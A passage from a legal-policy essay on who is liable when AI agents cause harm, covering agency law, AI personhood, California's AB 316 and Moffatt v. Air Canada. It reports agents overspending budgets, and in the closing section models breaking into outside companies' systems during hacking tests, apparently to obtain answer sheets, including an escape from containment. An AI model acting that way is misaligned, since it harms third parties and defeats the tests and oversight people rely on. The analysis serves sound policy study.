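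Ayres and Balkin's solution is to use objective standards. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or would compare its conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable person. The people and companies using the program would be responsible if it fell short. If a human adviser owes clients the highest standard of care, a company that gives the adviser's job to an AI would owe them the same. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law is more lenient toward people who meant no harm mainly to protect their liberty, and that programs have no liberty to protect.

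The proposal covers responsibility for using an AI agent, for training or supervising it carelessly, and for hosting it for others. Developers of a chatbot that might defame people would have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system. They would also have to warn users of high risks, but a warning would not excuse a careless design. For Priya's agent, the duties would include testing whether it keeps to a budget when a seller offers a discount, and blocking any payment that exceeds the budget.

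This approach works well when an AI system lacks intentions, but less well when the system does something unexpected. A developer could still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a purchasing agent breaking into a mill's computers.

*Operational Agency*, the 2026 proposal to look for carelessness in a system's architecture, tries to make that argument harder. It rejects a direct use of agency law, partly because an AI system's autonomy weakens the control on which vicarious liability depends. Instead, courts would use three kinds of evidence about the system to judge the people behind it:

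- **Its goals** are evidence of intent. A purchasing agent might have been trained to complete as many orders as possible, with no penalty for overspending.
- **Its predictions** are evidence of what was foreseeable. If the agent's log gave a 90% chance that an order would break the limit, the developer could hardly call the result a surprise.
- **Its safeguards** are evidence of care. A court would ask whether the payment system enforced the limit or merely passed it to the model as an instruction.

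A developer would therefore have reason to build limits that the model cannot override and to act on the warnings its system produces. The duty grows with the system's abilities, since a model that predicts more gives its developer more notice. The developer would not be liable if neither a reasonable inquiry nor the system itself had flagged the danger, so the proposal stops short of strict liability. Courts would also need to treat missing records with suspicion, as under the European directive.

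*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a related approach, listing factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It argues that attributing such conduct to people through agency law serves the practical purposes of legal personality without granting it. But courts would need to be careful about whose intention they found. The more a system appears to have purposes of its own, the easier it is for a company to argue that the system was on a "frolic", acting outside the scope of its work for the company.

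### Agents that refuse illegal orders

These proposals make somebody pay after an agent causes harm. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes placing legal duties on the AI agent itself and requiring its designers to make it obey them. The agent would have these duties without becoming a legal person. It would serve its principal loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as core criminal and constitutional law.

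O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned about "AI henchmen", agents that will do anything their principals ask. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by henchmen would lose that protection. Liability is a weak substitute there because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. They therefore present their proposal as a complement to liability for principals, and would apply it first where the stakes are highest.

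Current models can read statutes directly, so developers would not have to translate each law into computer code, as earlier writers often assumed. They would have to build an agent that finds the relevant law, reasons about it, keeps up with changes and consults a lawyer in hard cases. They would also have to train the agent to obey the law, since a model can identify an act as illegal and still do it.

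The proposal would help the bakery that lost its delivery, because breaking into the mill's system is a crime. It would do little for Priya, because it is usually not illegal for an agent to spend more than she allowed. A duty placed on software gives nobody a financial reason to comply unless the law also penalises the companies that build or use agents that break it. With such penalties, the argument about foreseeability would matter much less, because a regulator could test, before anyone is hurt, whether an agent refuses illegal acts.

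### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI*, which criticised the choice between blaming only the user and blaming only the maker, draws more closely on employment and contracting law. One of its cases resembles Priya's. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

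Heyneman chose the goal but not the means, which the proposal treats like hiring an independent contractor. Liability would therefore usually fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent agree to large payments without a cap or a confirmation step, rather than on Heyneman. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether (a "computational frolic"), the user is no longer liable, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective product.

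The proposed Reasonable Agent Standard would require developers to build four things:

1. **Confirmation gates.** The agent must describe any high-risk action and get approval first. This covers actions that are irreversible, affect other people or have serious financial or legal consequences.
2. **Information about reliability.** Users must be able to see sources and signs of uncertainty before they act on a recommendation.
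3. **Checks during the task.** The system must periodically verify that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by renewing permissions or limiting the number of actions it can take.
4. **Tamper-evident logs.** If records are missing, a court can hold that against the company that controlled them.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already have settings that require approval for technical risks, like running commands or using the network. The standard would extend this to legal and financial risks. A court can easily check whether such features exist, but it should also check whether they work, because people approve requests they haven't read. The proposal partly allows for this, since a user who knowingly turned on an autonomous mode might share the blame, but only for risks that a specific warning had covered.

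Making the developer liable is a policy choice that the contractor analogy doesn't require. A contractor ordinarily pays for its own mistakes, but here the contractor is software, which can't pay. Strict product liability may also do little for Heyneman or Priya, because their losses are purely financial.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts have already used agency law against an AI company. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that every one rejected him. He sued Workday in federal court in California, claiming that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In the court's theory, the alleged agent is Workday itself and the employers are its principals, although some news reports described the software as the agent.

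Treating the company that supplies the software as the agent avoids the question of whether software can be one. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, so an agent can be liable in its own right. In Mobley v. Workday, the court rejected the argument in July 2024 that Workday was an employment agency. But it found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their traditional hiring role to Workday, whose tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. The court let Mobley's disparate impact claims continue. Such claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended that.

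In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. In August it ordered Workday to produce a list of employers that had used certain Workday AI features. None of these orders found that the software discriminated. The case was still under way in February 2026, according to *Operational Agency*.

Under the agency theory, a vendor's legal exposure grows as its software takes over more of the hiring decision. The case against a vendor would be much weaker if its program sorted applicants by a rule the employer had typed in. Workday cannot easily defend itself by stressing how independently its tools judge candidates, because that supports the claim that employers delegated hiring to it. A vendor worried about such claims has reason to test its tools for bias and to leave more decisions to employers. It might also relabel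 its rejections as "recommendations", so courts should look at how often employers depart from them. Employers remain responsible for their own hiring in any case.

### When an agent abandons its task

Vicarious liability rewards supervision because the principal pays even if nobody can prove that it was careless. But it has a serious weakness if courts also limit it to acts in the course of employment. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company and not acting in the course of his employment. An AI system that pursued its own goal against its principal's wishes would closely resemble that auditor. AI safety researchers particularly want developers to prevent this kind of failure, yet a court could excuse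 the developer because the system had strayed so far from its assigned work.

In the earlier example of an agent that moves money, the autonomous design causes $5 million of expected harm. Suppose $4 million of that comes from the agent abandoning its task and $1 million from ordinary mistakes, and that the $2 million controls prevent only the first kind. If the developer is the principal and pays for all the harm, it adds the controls, as it did under strict liability, because they lower its total cost from $5 million to $3 million. If abandoning the task takes the agent outside its scope, the autonomous design costs the developer only $1 million, while the controlled one still costs $3 million. The developer would then leave the controls out even if they were almost free, because they prevent $4 million of harm without reducing its liability.

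Limits on authority create a similar but smaller problem. If no principal were bound when the agent exceeded its budget, the mill would bear the loss, and the companies behind the agent would have little reason to enforce the budget.

Lior replies that everything an AI agent does falls within the scope of its agency. The usual reason for limiting scope is that a human employee has a private life that the employer neither controls nor benefits from, so it would be unfair to make the employer pay for harm the employee causes in it. That reason does not apply to an AI agent, which runs only because somebody built it and put it to work.

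This is persuasive, but part of Lior's argument is that AI systems serve a single purpose and have no truly autonomous side. She accepts that the analogy may no longer fit if they outgrow their role as servants. A developer could then use her reasoning to claim that its system had outgrown that role, just when the rule mattered most. A legislature could prevent this by defining scope as everything the system does while it is running, whatever its apparent purpose. The frolic rule in *Acting with AI* also solves this problem, at least for harms that product law covers, because it makes the developer liable when the user's responsibility ends.

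Holding every principal responsible for all of an agent's conduct would be harsh on users like Priya, who might have to pay for the break-in at the mill even though she could not have stopped it. Joint and several liability would let the other bakery collect from whichever principal had the money, but it would leave the principals to divide the cost among themselves.

The division of liability between developer and deployer determines what the developer builds. An equal split gives the developer no financial reason to prefer control, as in the earlier example of shared strict liability. If the developer instead bears all the harm that its controls would have prevented and half of the rest, the autonomous design costs it $4.5 million and the controlled one $2.5 million. A contract that made the deployer cover the developer's share could remove this incentive, unless deployers understood the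 risk well enough to demand a lower price. The developer would also have to pay the full amount if the deployer went bankrupt, which gives it a reason to be careful about who uses its agents.

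## Should an AI system answer for itself as a legal person?

Agency law can make people pay damages for what an AI agent does, but the agent itself cannot pay because a program owns nothing. A legislature could change that by making some AI systems legal persons, which could own money and lose it in lawsuits.

Legal personality is a set of capacities, mainly to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it. If Priya incorporates her bakery, the company owns the ovens and owes the mill for the flour. If it goes bankrupt, the mill normally cannot take Priya's house, a protection called limited liability. Legislators can grant some capacities and withhold others, and a company cannot vote or marry.

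None of these capacities requires a mind, since a company can sue although it feels nothing. Having a mind isn't enough to confer them either, since a dog can suffer but cannot own property. Whether an AI system is conscious therefore doesn't determine whether it is a legal person. Most proposals for AI personhood concern money and lawsuits, although much of the political argument is about consciousness.

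### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on liability for robots. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), its non-binding resolution, listed options to study, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

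The Parliament was worried about a gap in the law. Existing fault rules required a human who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and there might be no such human when a robot learned from its own experience. But the same resolution held that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible, and that the more autonomous a robot was, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Under that rule, making a robot more autonomous increases its developer's liability. Electronic personhood could create the opposite incentive, because a developer could shift liability to the robot by making it autonomous enough to qualify.

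In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing the idea. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that company law was a poor model, because a company has people behind it who direct it. The Commission never proposed the new status, and an expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that robots did not need legal personality. The Parliament dropped the idea in its 2020 plan for operator liability, stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

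### The American bans

No American state treats AI systems as legal persons, and several have moved to make sure that none will. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted bills in 12 states since 2022, four of which had become law by September 2026:

- **Idaho (2022).** The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall not be granted personhood. Companies and other bodies that the state already recognized keep their status.
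- **North Dakota (2023).** The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state's code.
- **Utah (2024).** The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI, or in land, weather and astronomical objects. The Utah Legislature defined personhood to include obligations as well as rights, so a court could not order an AI system to pay damages either.
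- **Tennessee (2026).** The new law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the term "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Orrick's *Tennessee*, a law firm's summary, gives its effective date as 23 April.

The Tennessee sponsors pointed to robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and barring them from marrying. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare them non-sentient, but it will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless it passes first. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's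 *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but Oklahoma was not among the four states with a ban in September.

Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that one motive for the bans is the fear that companies would use AI persons to evade responsibility. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that a blanket ban does nothing to strengthen corporate accountability, because courts can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. That seems right, since the four enacted laws prevent judges from creating AI personhood, which no judge was about to do, and leave every existing liability rule unchanged. A developer could also still protect its own money from its agent's losses by putting the agent into an ordinary limited company. AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not address whether something that is not a person may run such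 a company.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a legal entity run by AI. In its example, someone in 2030 lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one chose to use the contractor's network.

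Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to the humans behind it, so that a victim has somebody to sue. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish it. They think thin identity is necessary but not enough. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and only Walmart could be held liable, the law would do nothing to deter the employee, who is best able to prevent the killings. They expect AI agents to pose the same problem, since nobody can watch every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of delegating to it.

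Punishment must also reach the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, punishing only one will not deter them, so a court has to treat them as a single agent. With AI systems, it may be impossible to tell from outside which situation applies.

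Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It would work like this:

1. The owners put their names on a public register. The A-corp can then own money and computing power, make contracts and be sued.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key that lets it act for the A-corp. It can issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
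3. Any action that carries the A-corp's digital credential counts as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot defend itself by saying that one of its agents went beyond its role.
4. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its assets. The AI systems that run it then have less money and computing power for their own goals, which gives them a reason to prevent the harm.

The third step would close the gap that the "frolic" rule leaves in employer liability, but only for actions that carry the credential. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public and require businesses to check agents' credentials before dealing with them. Those checks would help more with purchases and contracts than with break-ins, because an agent that breaks into a booking system does not present a credential.

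The most ingenious part of the scheme is how it handles copies. A new copy of an AI manager has no money or authority until the original shares some. If the original wants a flight to Istanbul booked and doesn't mind which copy books it, it can safely give an exact copy full access. If it wants to book the flight itself, an exact copy will want the same for itself, so the original will treat it as a rival and withhold access. It might let a copy instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen look up taxi prices and nothing else. An A-corp that trusted the wrong copies would waste its money and fail, so the survivors should tend to act as single agents. A court would only have to ask which A-corp had authorized an action, not whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen.

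This selection process favors A-corps that make money, which are not always the ones that cause the least harm. If victims cannot trace a loss or do not sue, an A-corp that imposes losses on strangers will outlast a more careful competitor.

The scheme also depends on whether AI systems would respond to the prospect of paying damages. Arbel and colleagues argue that anything that pursues goals adapts to costs, whether or not it can feel fear, and in their online simulation, language models change their choices as legal payoffs change. That is some evidence, but responding to a penalty described in a simulation is easier than weighing a lawsuit years away. Lena's agent had finished its task once she was in the class, so a later claim against its assets might not have mattered to it. The threat would work better on an agent that managed a business for years and needed money to continue.

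Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, doubts that an agent can be "fined in any meaningful way" and would rely on permanent digital records of its conduct. But Xu also wants agents to hold assets and trade without any human sponsor. If such an agent hurt somebody and had no money left, the victim might have nobody to sue.

### Would rights make AI systems safer?

Salib and Goldstein had already made a broader argument for AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider advanced AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. Humans and AI systems might each fear that the other will attack, and each would do better by striking first, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties end up worse off because each follows its own interest.

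Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. Suppose an AI system could seize resources worth $50 million to it, after allowing for the risk of failure, or could earn $8 million a year by trading with people. Seizing the resources is worth more than one year of trade, but ten years of trade brings in $80 million, so over that period the system does better by trading, provided it expects people to keep their agreements. People who profit from the trade also have a reason not to shut the system down. Salib and Goldstein think a rule against needlessly harming AI systems would do much less for safety, because it would not create these continuing gains.

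The argument is strongest while the two sides need each other. If the same system became able to seize $500 million, ten years of trade at the old rate would no longer be enough. Owning property could also help it gain that ability, and AI Frontiers warns that a rogue agent might use legal rights to accumulate wealth and power. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns, and that other A-corps would want to defend a legal order they profited from. Neither safeguard would help much against a system that hid its intentions until it was strong enough to ignore the courts.

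The A-corp may also fail to deliver these rights. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that its human owners could take its savings as dividends and close it down. They suggest that owners might let a successful AI manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. But an AI system that expected to lose everything would have little reason to save or to fear a fine.

### Who keeps the profits?

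Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed electronic personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that legislators could make an AI system a legal person, since personality is a legal fiction that can cover almost anything. But they objected that people would use artificial persons as liability shields, and that victims would struggle to hold such persons to account.

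Separate legal personality has also protected governments from debts. A group of states set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that the member states did not have to pay those debts, because the Council was a separate legal person. The creditors later recovered only part of their money in a settlement.

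An AI entity could do the same for its creator. The autonomous design of the agent that moves money has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Suppose the developer places the agent in a separate AI entity that has $1 million in assets and pays its profits to the developer every month. If the accident happens, the entity loses its $1 million and the victims bear the other $99 million. The $2 million controls, which reduce the chance of an accident to 1%, would cut the developer's expected loss only from $50,000 to $10,000, so no developer would buy them for that reason.

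Even if the agent earned only $3 million over its life, and so was expected to do more harm than good, its developer would still come out $2.95 million ahead.

This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the developer has chosen how little the defendant owns. Low funding also weakens the AI system's own incentives, because an AI manager that cared only about the entity's money could not lose more than $1 million, however much harm it caused.

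### Capital, insurance and the creator's own money

Legislators could try to fix this in three ways. The table applies each to the same agent, assuming that the entity is strictly liable and the developer supplies its money. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Developer's cost, autonomous design | Developer's cost, controlled design | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity holds $1 million | 0.05 | 2.01 | Autonomous |
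| Minimum capital of $20 million | 1 | 2.2 | Autonomous |
| Minimum capital of $60 million | 3 | 2.6 | Controlled |
| Full insurance, priced by design | 5 | 3 | Controlled |
| Full insurance, same price for all | 5 | 7 | Autonomous |
| Developer pays what the entity cannot | 5 | 3 | Controlled |

**Minimum capital** works only above the $50 million threshold calculated earlier. It would need limits on dividends, or the developer could put the money in and take it out again. Those limits would also protect any savings meant to motivate the AI system. A fixed requirement per entity would be too low if one entity ran thousands of copies of an agent, so the amount should rise with the scale of the activity. Somebody like Tom, who never chose to deal with the agent, can't avoid A-corps with too little money for the risks they take, the way Arbel and colleagues expect customers to.

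**Compulsory insurance** lets a small developer cover a large risk without holding $50 million. But if insurers charge everyone the same, developers leave the controls out and the common price rises to $5 million. One option the European Parliament raised in 2017, a single compensation fund for all smart robots, would have had the same problem. Companies that contributed would have had limited liability, and the fund might have been financed by a one-off fee. Unless that fee varied with the risk, companies would have had little financial reason to make their robots safer once they had paid it. Insurers would also have to prepare for many claims at once, because a flaw in one popular model could affect every entity that used it.

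Companies may also respond to a legal minimum by buying only that much insurance. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued the man who controlled the company that owned it. He allegedly controlled ten such companies, each with two taxis and the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The state's highest court held that splitting up the business and buying only the minimum insurance was not enough to make him personally liable. A developer could similarly divide its agents among many entities and buy the minimum insurance for each.

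**Holding the creator liable alongside the entity** deals with the problem most directly. If the developer has to pay whatever the entity cannot, it faces the same costs as under ordinary strict liability and adds the controls. This works as long as the developer has enough money or insurance. Arbel and colleagues would not go as far. They would keep limited liability as the default, but let courts hold owners liable if they underfund an A-corp or could reasonably have prevented the harm. People who carelessly create a dangerous system would also be liable. This proposal brings back the earlier problems of unforeseeable harm and of developers who escape liability by giving up control.

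They favor limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register their agents voluntarily. Full liability for the creator would remove that incentive, so a legislature that chose full liability would have to make registration compulsory from the start. It could instead reward control by offering limited liability only to entities that carry full insurance and run agents their owners can reliably stop.

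## Can a company defend itself by saying that its AI acted on its own?

A company can blame its AI system in court even if the system is not a legal person. Air Canada came close to doing this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline accepted such requests only before the flight, so it refused him the discount. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

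Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline had not explained, though news reports have attributed them to the airline. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on the same subject, reproduces the passage. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

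The autonomy defence is the argument that a defendant is not liable because an AI system caused the harm on its own. A company that loses this argument can still win the case. Rivers held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. His ruling does not bind other courts.

### California's ban

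California banned the autonomy defence before any company was known to have won with it. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil lawsuit that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The final version of the bill passed the state Senate 38 to 0 and the Assembly 78 to 0, according to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025).

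The law firm Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that the law covers the whole supply chain. That includes the company that trained a model, a company that fine-tuned it and a business that used it, even one that could see little of how the model worked. The law also covers ordinary users. If Tom sued in California over his gym class, neither Lena nor the developer could defend themselves by saying that the agent had decided to cancel his place. The law does not specify which of them should pay, and it does not apply to criminal prosecutions.

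Supporters of California's AB 316 mainly wanted to preserve the incentive to be careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reasons in *AB 316* (2025) that immunity from liability relieves people of the responsibility to take care. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, told the governor in its *Request for Signature* (2025) that an AI system has no bank account or insurance, so victims would get nothing if companies could blame it. The institute compared such a company to a negligent dog owner who blames the dog. It also cited Glimpse AI, which had declined to restrict what its chatbot said about suicide on the grounds that this would censor its "AI's language and thoughts".

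Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected that the bill was premature because it limited what companies could argue before legislators had settled when people could sue. TechNet, another industry group, feared that the bill would create strict liability by stopping companies from arguing that a harm was unforeseeable, that they had designed the system carefully or that the user was at fault. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later narrowed the complaint, saying that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case. In September 2025 the legislature added a clause that protects defendants' other arguments, and this removed the opposition, according to the Children's Advocacy Institute.

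### The arguments that remain

The added clause lets defendants present evidence on causation, on foreseeability and on other people's fault.

The ban probably matters most for causation. In tort law, an independent event can break the causal link between a careless act and the harm that follows. If a mechanic repairs a car's brakes badly and a thief then deliberately drives the car into a crowd, the thief's crime will probably relieve the mechanic of liability. AB 316 stops a developer from arguing that its own system's decision was such an event. The developer can still argue that a hacker had taken over the system, or that the harm would have happened anyway.

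A defendant can also blame others. The developer could tell a jury that the gym's software was badly designed and that Lena's instructions were careless. California juries divide fault by percentage, and each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for losses such as pain and distress. The clause refers to the fault of "any other person or entity", so a developer should not be able to assign 60% of the blame to its own model.

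It is less clear whether a company could defend itself by arguing that its agent had acted outside the scope of its work. The Assembly committee asked whether the owners of rogue AI would argue this, as employers do when an employee goes on a frolic. A court could treat the argument as a form of the autonomy defence, since both rely on the system having pursued something nobody asked for. But a claimant who relies on vicarious liability must normally show that the wrong fell within the scope of the work, and AB 316 does not change what claimants must prove.

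### Does "we could not have foreseen this" bring the defence back?

A developer that is not allowed to argue that its AI acted autonomously may still argue that nobody could have expected what the AI did. This can bring back much of the barred defense, because the evidence for the two claims would be nearly the same.

The legislature's final analysis of the bill says that defendants might argue that an AI system acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but it also says that the bill does not exclude evidence on foreseeability. The first statement dates from before the legislature added the clause allowing that evidence, so courts will probably follow the clause.

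In an easy case from the analysis, a software company skips tests of how its navigation system handles construction zones, and a car accelerates at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. Road closures are common, so the company could hardly call the accident unforeseeable. Cases are harder when the system does something nobody had seen before.

Much therefore depends on how much detail a defendant must have foreseen. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a Californian freeway for a snack, and a pickup truck veered off the road and hit his trailer, killing the pickup's driver. The state's Supreme Court held that, for a duty of care, it was enough that vehicles foreseeably leave the road and hit others parked beside it, whether or not the truck driver could have foreseen that particular collision. The details still mattered when the jury decided who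 had been careless, and it assigned 90% of the fault to the pickup's driver.

By the same reasoning, a developer owes a duty of care if AI agents sometimes interfere with other people's accounts or computers. The developer does not need to have predicted how a particular agent would do it.

For the later stages of a case, a good way to decide how specifically to describe the harm is to start from the precaution the developer left out. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If a careful developer would have made Lena's agent ask for approval before changing a stranger's booking because of the risk to strangers, Tom's loss is foreseeable even if nobody knew about the flaw in the gym's software. "The agent might do something harmful" is too vague, because it does not point to any precaution. "The agent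 will use this flaw to cancel Tom's place" is too specific, because the developer could have added the approval step without knowing about the flaw.

If courts accept narrower descriptions of the harm, AB 316 will change little. In the example of the agent that moves money, the autonomous design causes $5 million of expected harm and the controls cost $2 million. If courts applying negligence law accepted the autonomy defence in 10% of cases and found the harm unforeseeable in 65% of the rest, the autonomous design would cost the developer about $1.6 million. Banning the autonomy defence would raise this to $1.75 million, still less than the controls cost. If courts described the harm more broadly and found it unforeseeable only 30% of the time, the autonomous design would cost $3.5 million and the developer would add the controls.

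The EU avoids much of this argument for physical injuries, because recital 32 of its product directive holds manufacturers responsible for designs that can develop unexpected behavior. In California, companies will have to rely more on evidence that they were careful, which gives them a reason to test their systems. Baker Botts advises them to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight.

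### The test of intent in Texas

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on the same day as AB 316. As Baker Botts notes, it emphasizes intentional misconduct rather than the harm a system causes. For example, it forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A system's unequal results alone do not prove an intent to discriminate. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

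A company does not need the autonomy defence under a law like this, because if its system does something that surprised everyone, nobody intended the result and the company has not broken the law. The Act therefore gives developers a reason not to build harmful systems deliberately, but little reason to make their systems predictable. That incentive has to come from ordinary negligence law, which the Act leaves in place. The Act does encourage companies to look for problems, because a company that discovers its own violation through testing can use that as a defence.

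### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the models were trying to get the test's answer sheets. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no changes to its public models or datasets (Virtualization Review, *Just before Hugging Face breach AI kill switch bill was introduced*, 2026).

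Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also entered outside companies' systems. *Ninth Circuit* (Masnick, 2026) explains that some of the prompts had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had left the models connected to real systems.

If employees had done the same things, prosecutors would probably have charged them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would "read like a criminal indictment". But the federal hacking statute, the CFAA, covers only intentional access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic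 had told the models to break into another company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, it was hard to decide who had used the tool. That question is easier here, because the companies were running their own models and no customer was involved. The problem is that the companies did not mean to enter anyone's system.

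Some people have compared the incidents to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread much further than its author, Robert Morris, had expected and disabled part of the early internet. Morris had not meant to cause damage, but he was convicted because he had written the program to enter other people's computers without permission, and an appeals court held in 1991 that this was the intention that mattered. The AI companies' staff did not intend any unauthorized access.

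A court could attribute the models' apparent purpose to the company, much as Ayres and Balkin propose for civil cases. That is harder to justify in a criminal case, where a conviction is supposed to show that someone chose to do wrong.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The nonprofit wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and does not ask for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously. But the computer-access law applies to people who act knowingly, so OpenAI can still argue that it did not know what its agents were doing.

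### Claims in negligence

Negligence law suits these incidents better because the claimant does not have to show that anybody chose the break-in. The claim would be about decisions that people did make before and during the test:

- **Containment.** A company that tests hacking ability should make sure that the models cannot reach outsiders' computers. Anthropic's configuration error is an ordinary human mistake, and a claimant could describe it without mentioning autonomy at all.
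- **Instructions.** Telling a model that everything around it is simulated removes one reason for it to hold back, which makes a mistake in the containment more dangerous.
- **Monitoring.** 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, says that about 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. A court could ask why nobody noticed and stopped them sooner.

OpenAI has a better argument on foreseeability than Anthropic, because OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. But the company built that environment to keep the models in, so it recognized the risk of escape. The main dispute would be whether one barrier was enough, which a court could decide with the Hand test.

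Damages are the biggest obstacle. Hugging Face would probably claim the cost of investigating the incident and replacing its credentials, which is a purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income after a nearby gas leak, because the leak did not injure anyone at the businesses or damage their property. A court might treat deleted or corrupted data as damaged property, but it would find it harder to do so for data that an intruder only copied.

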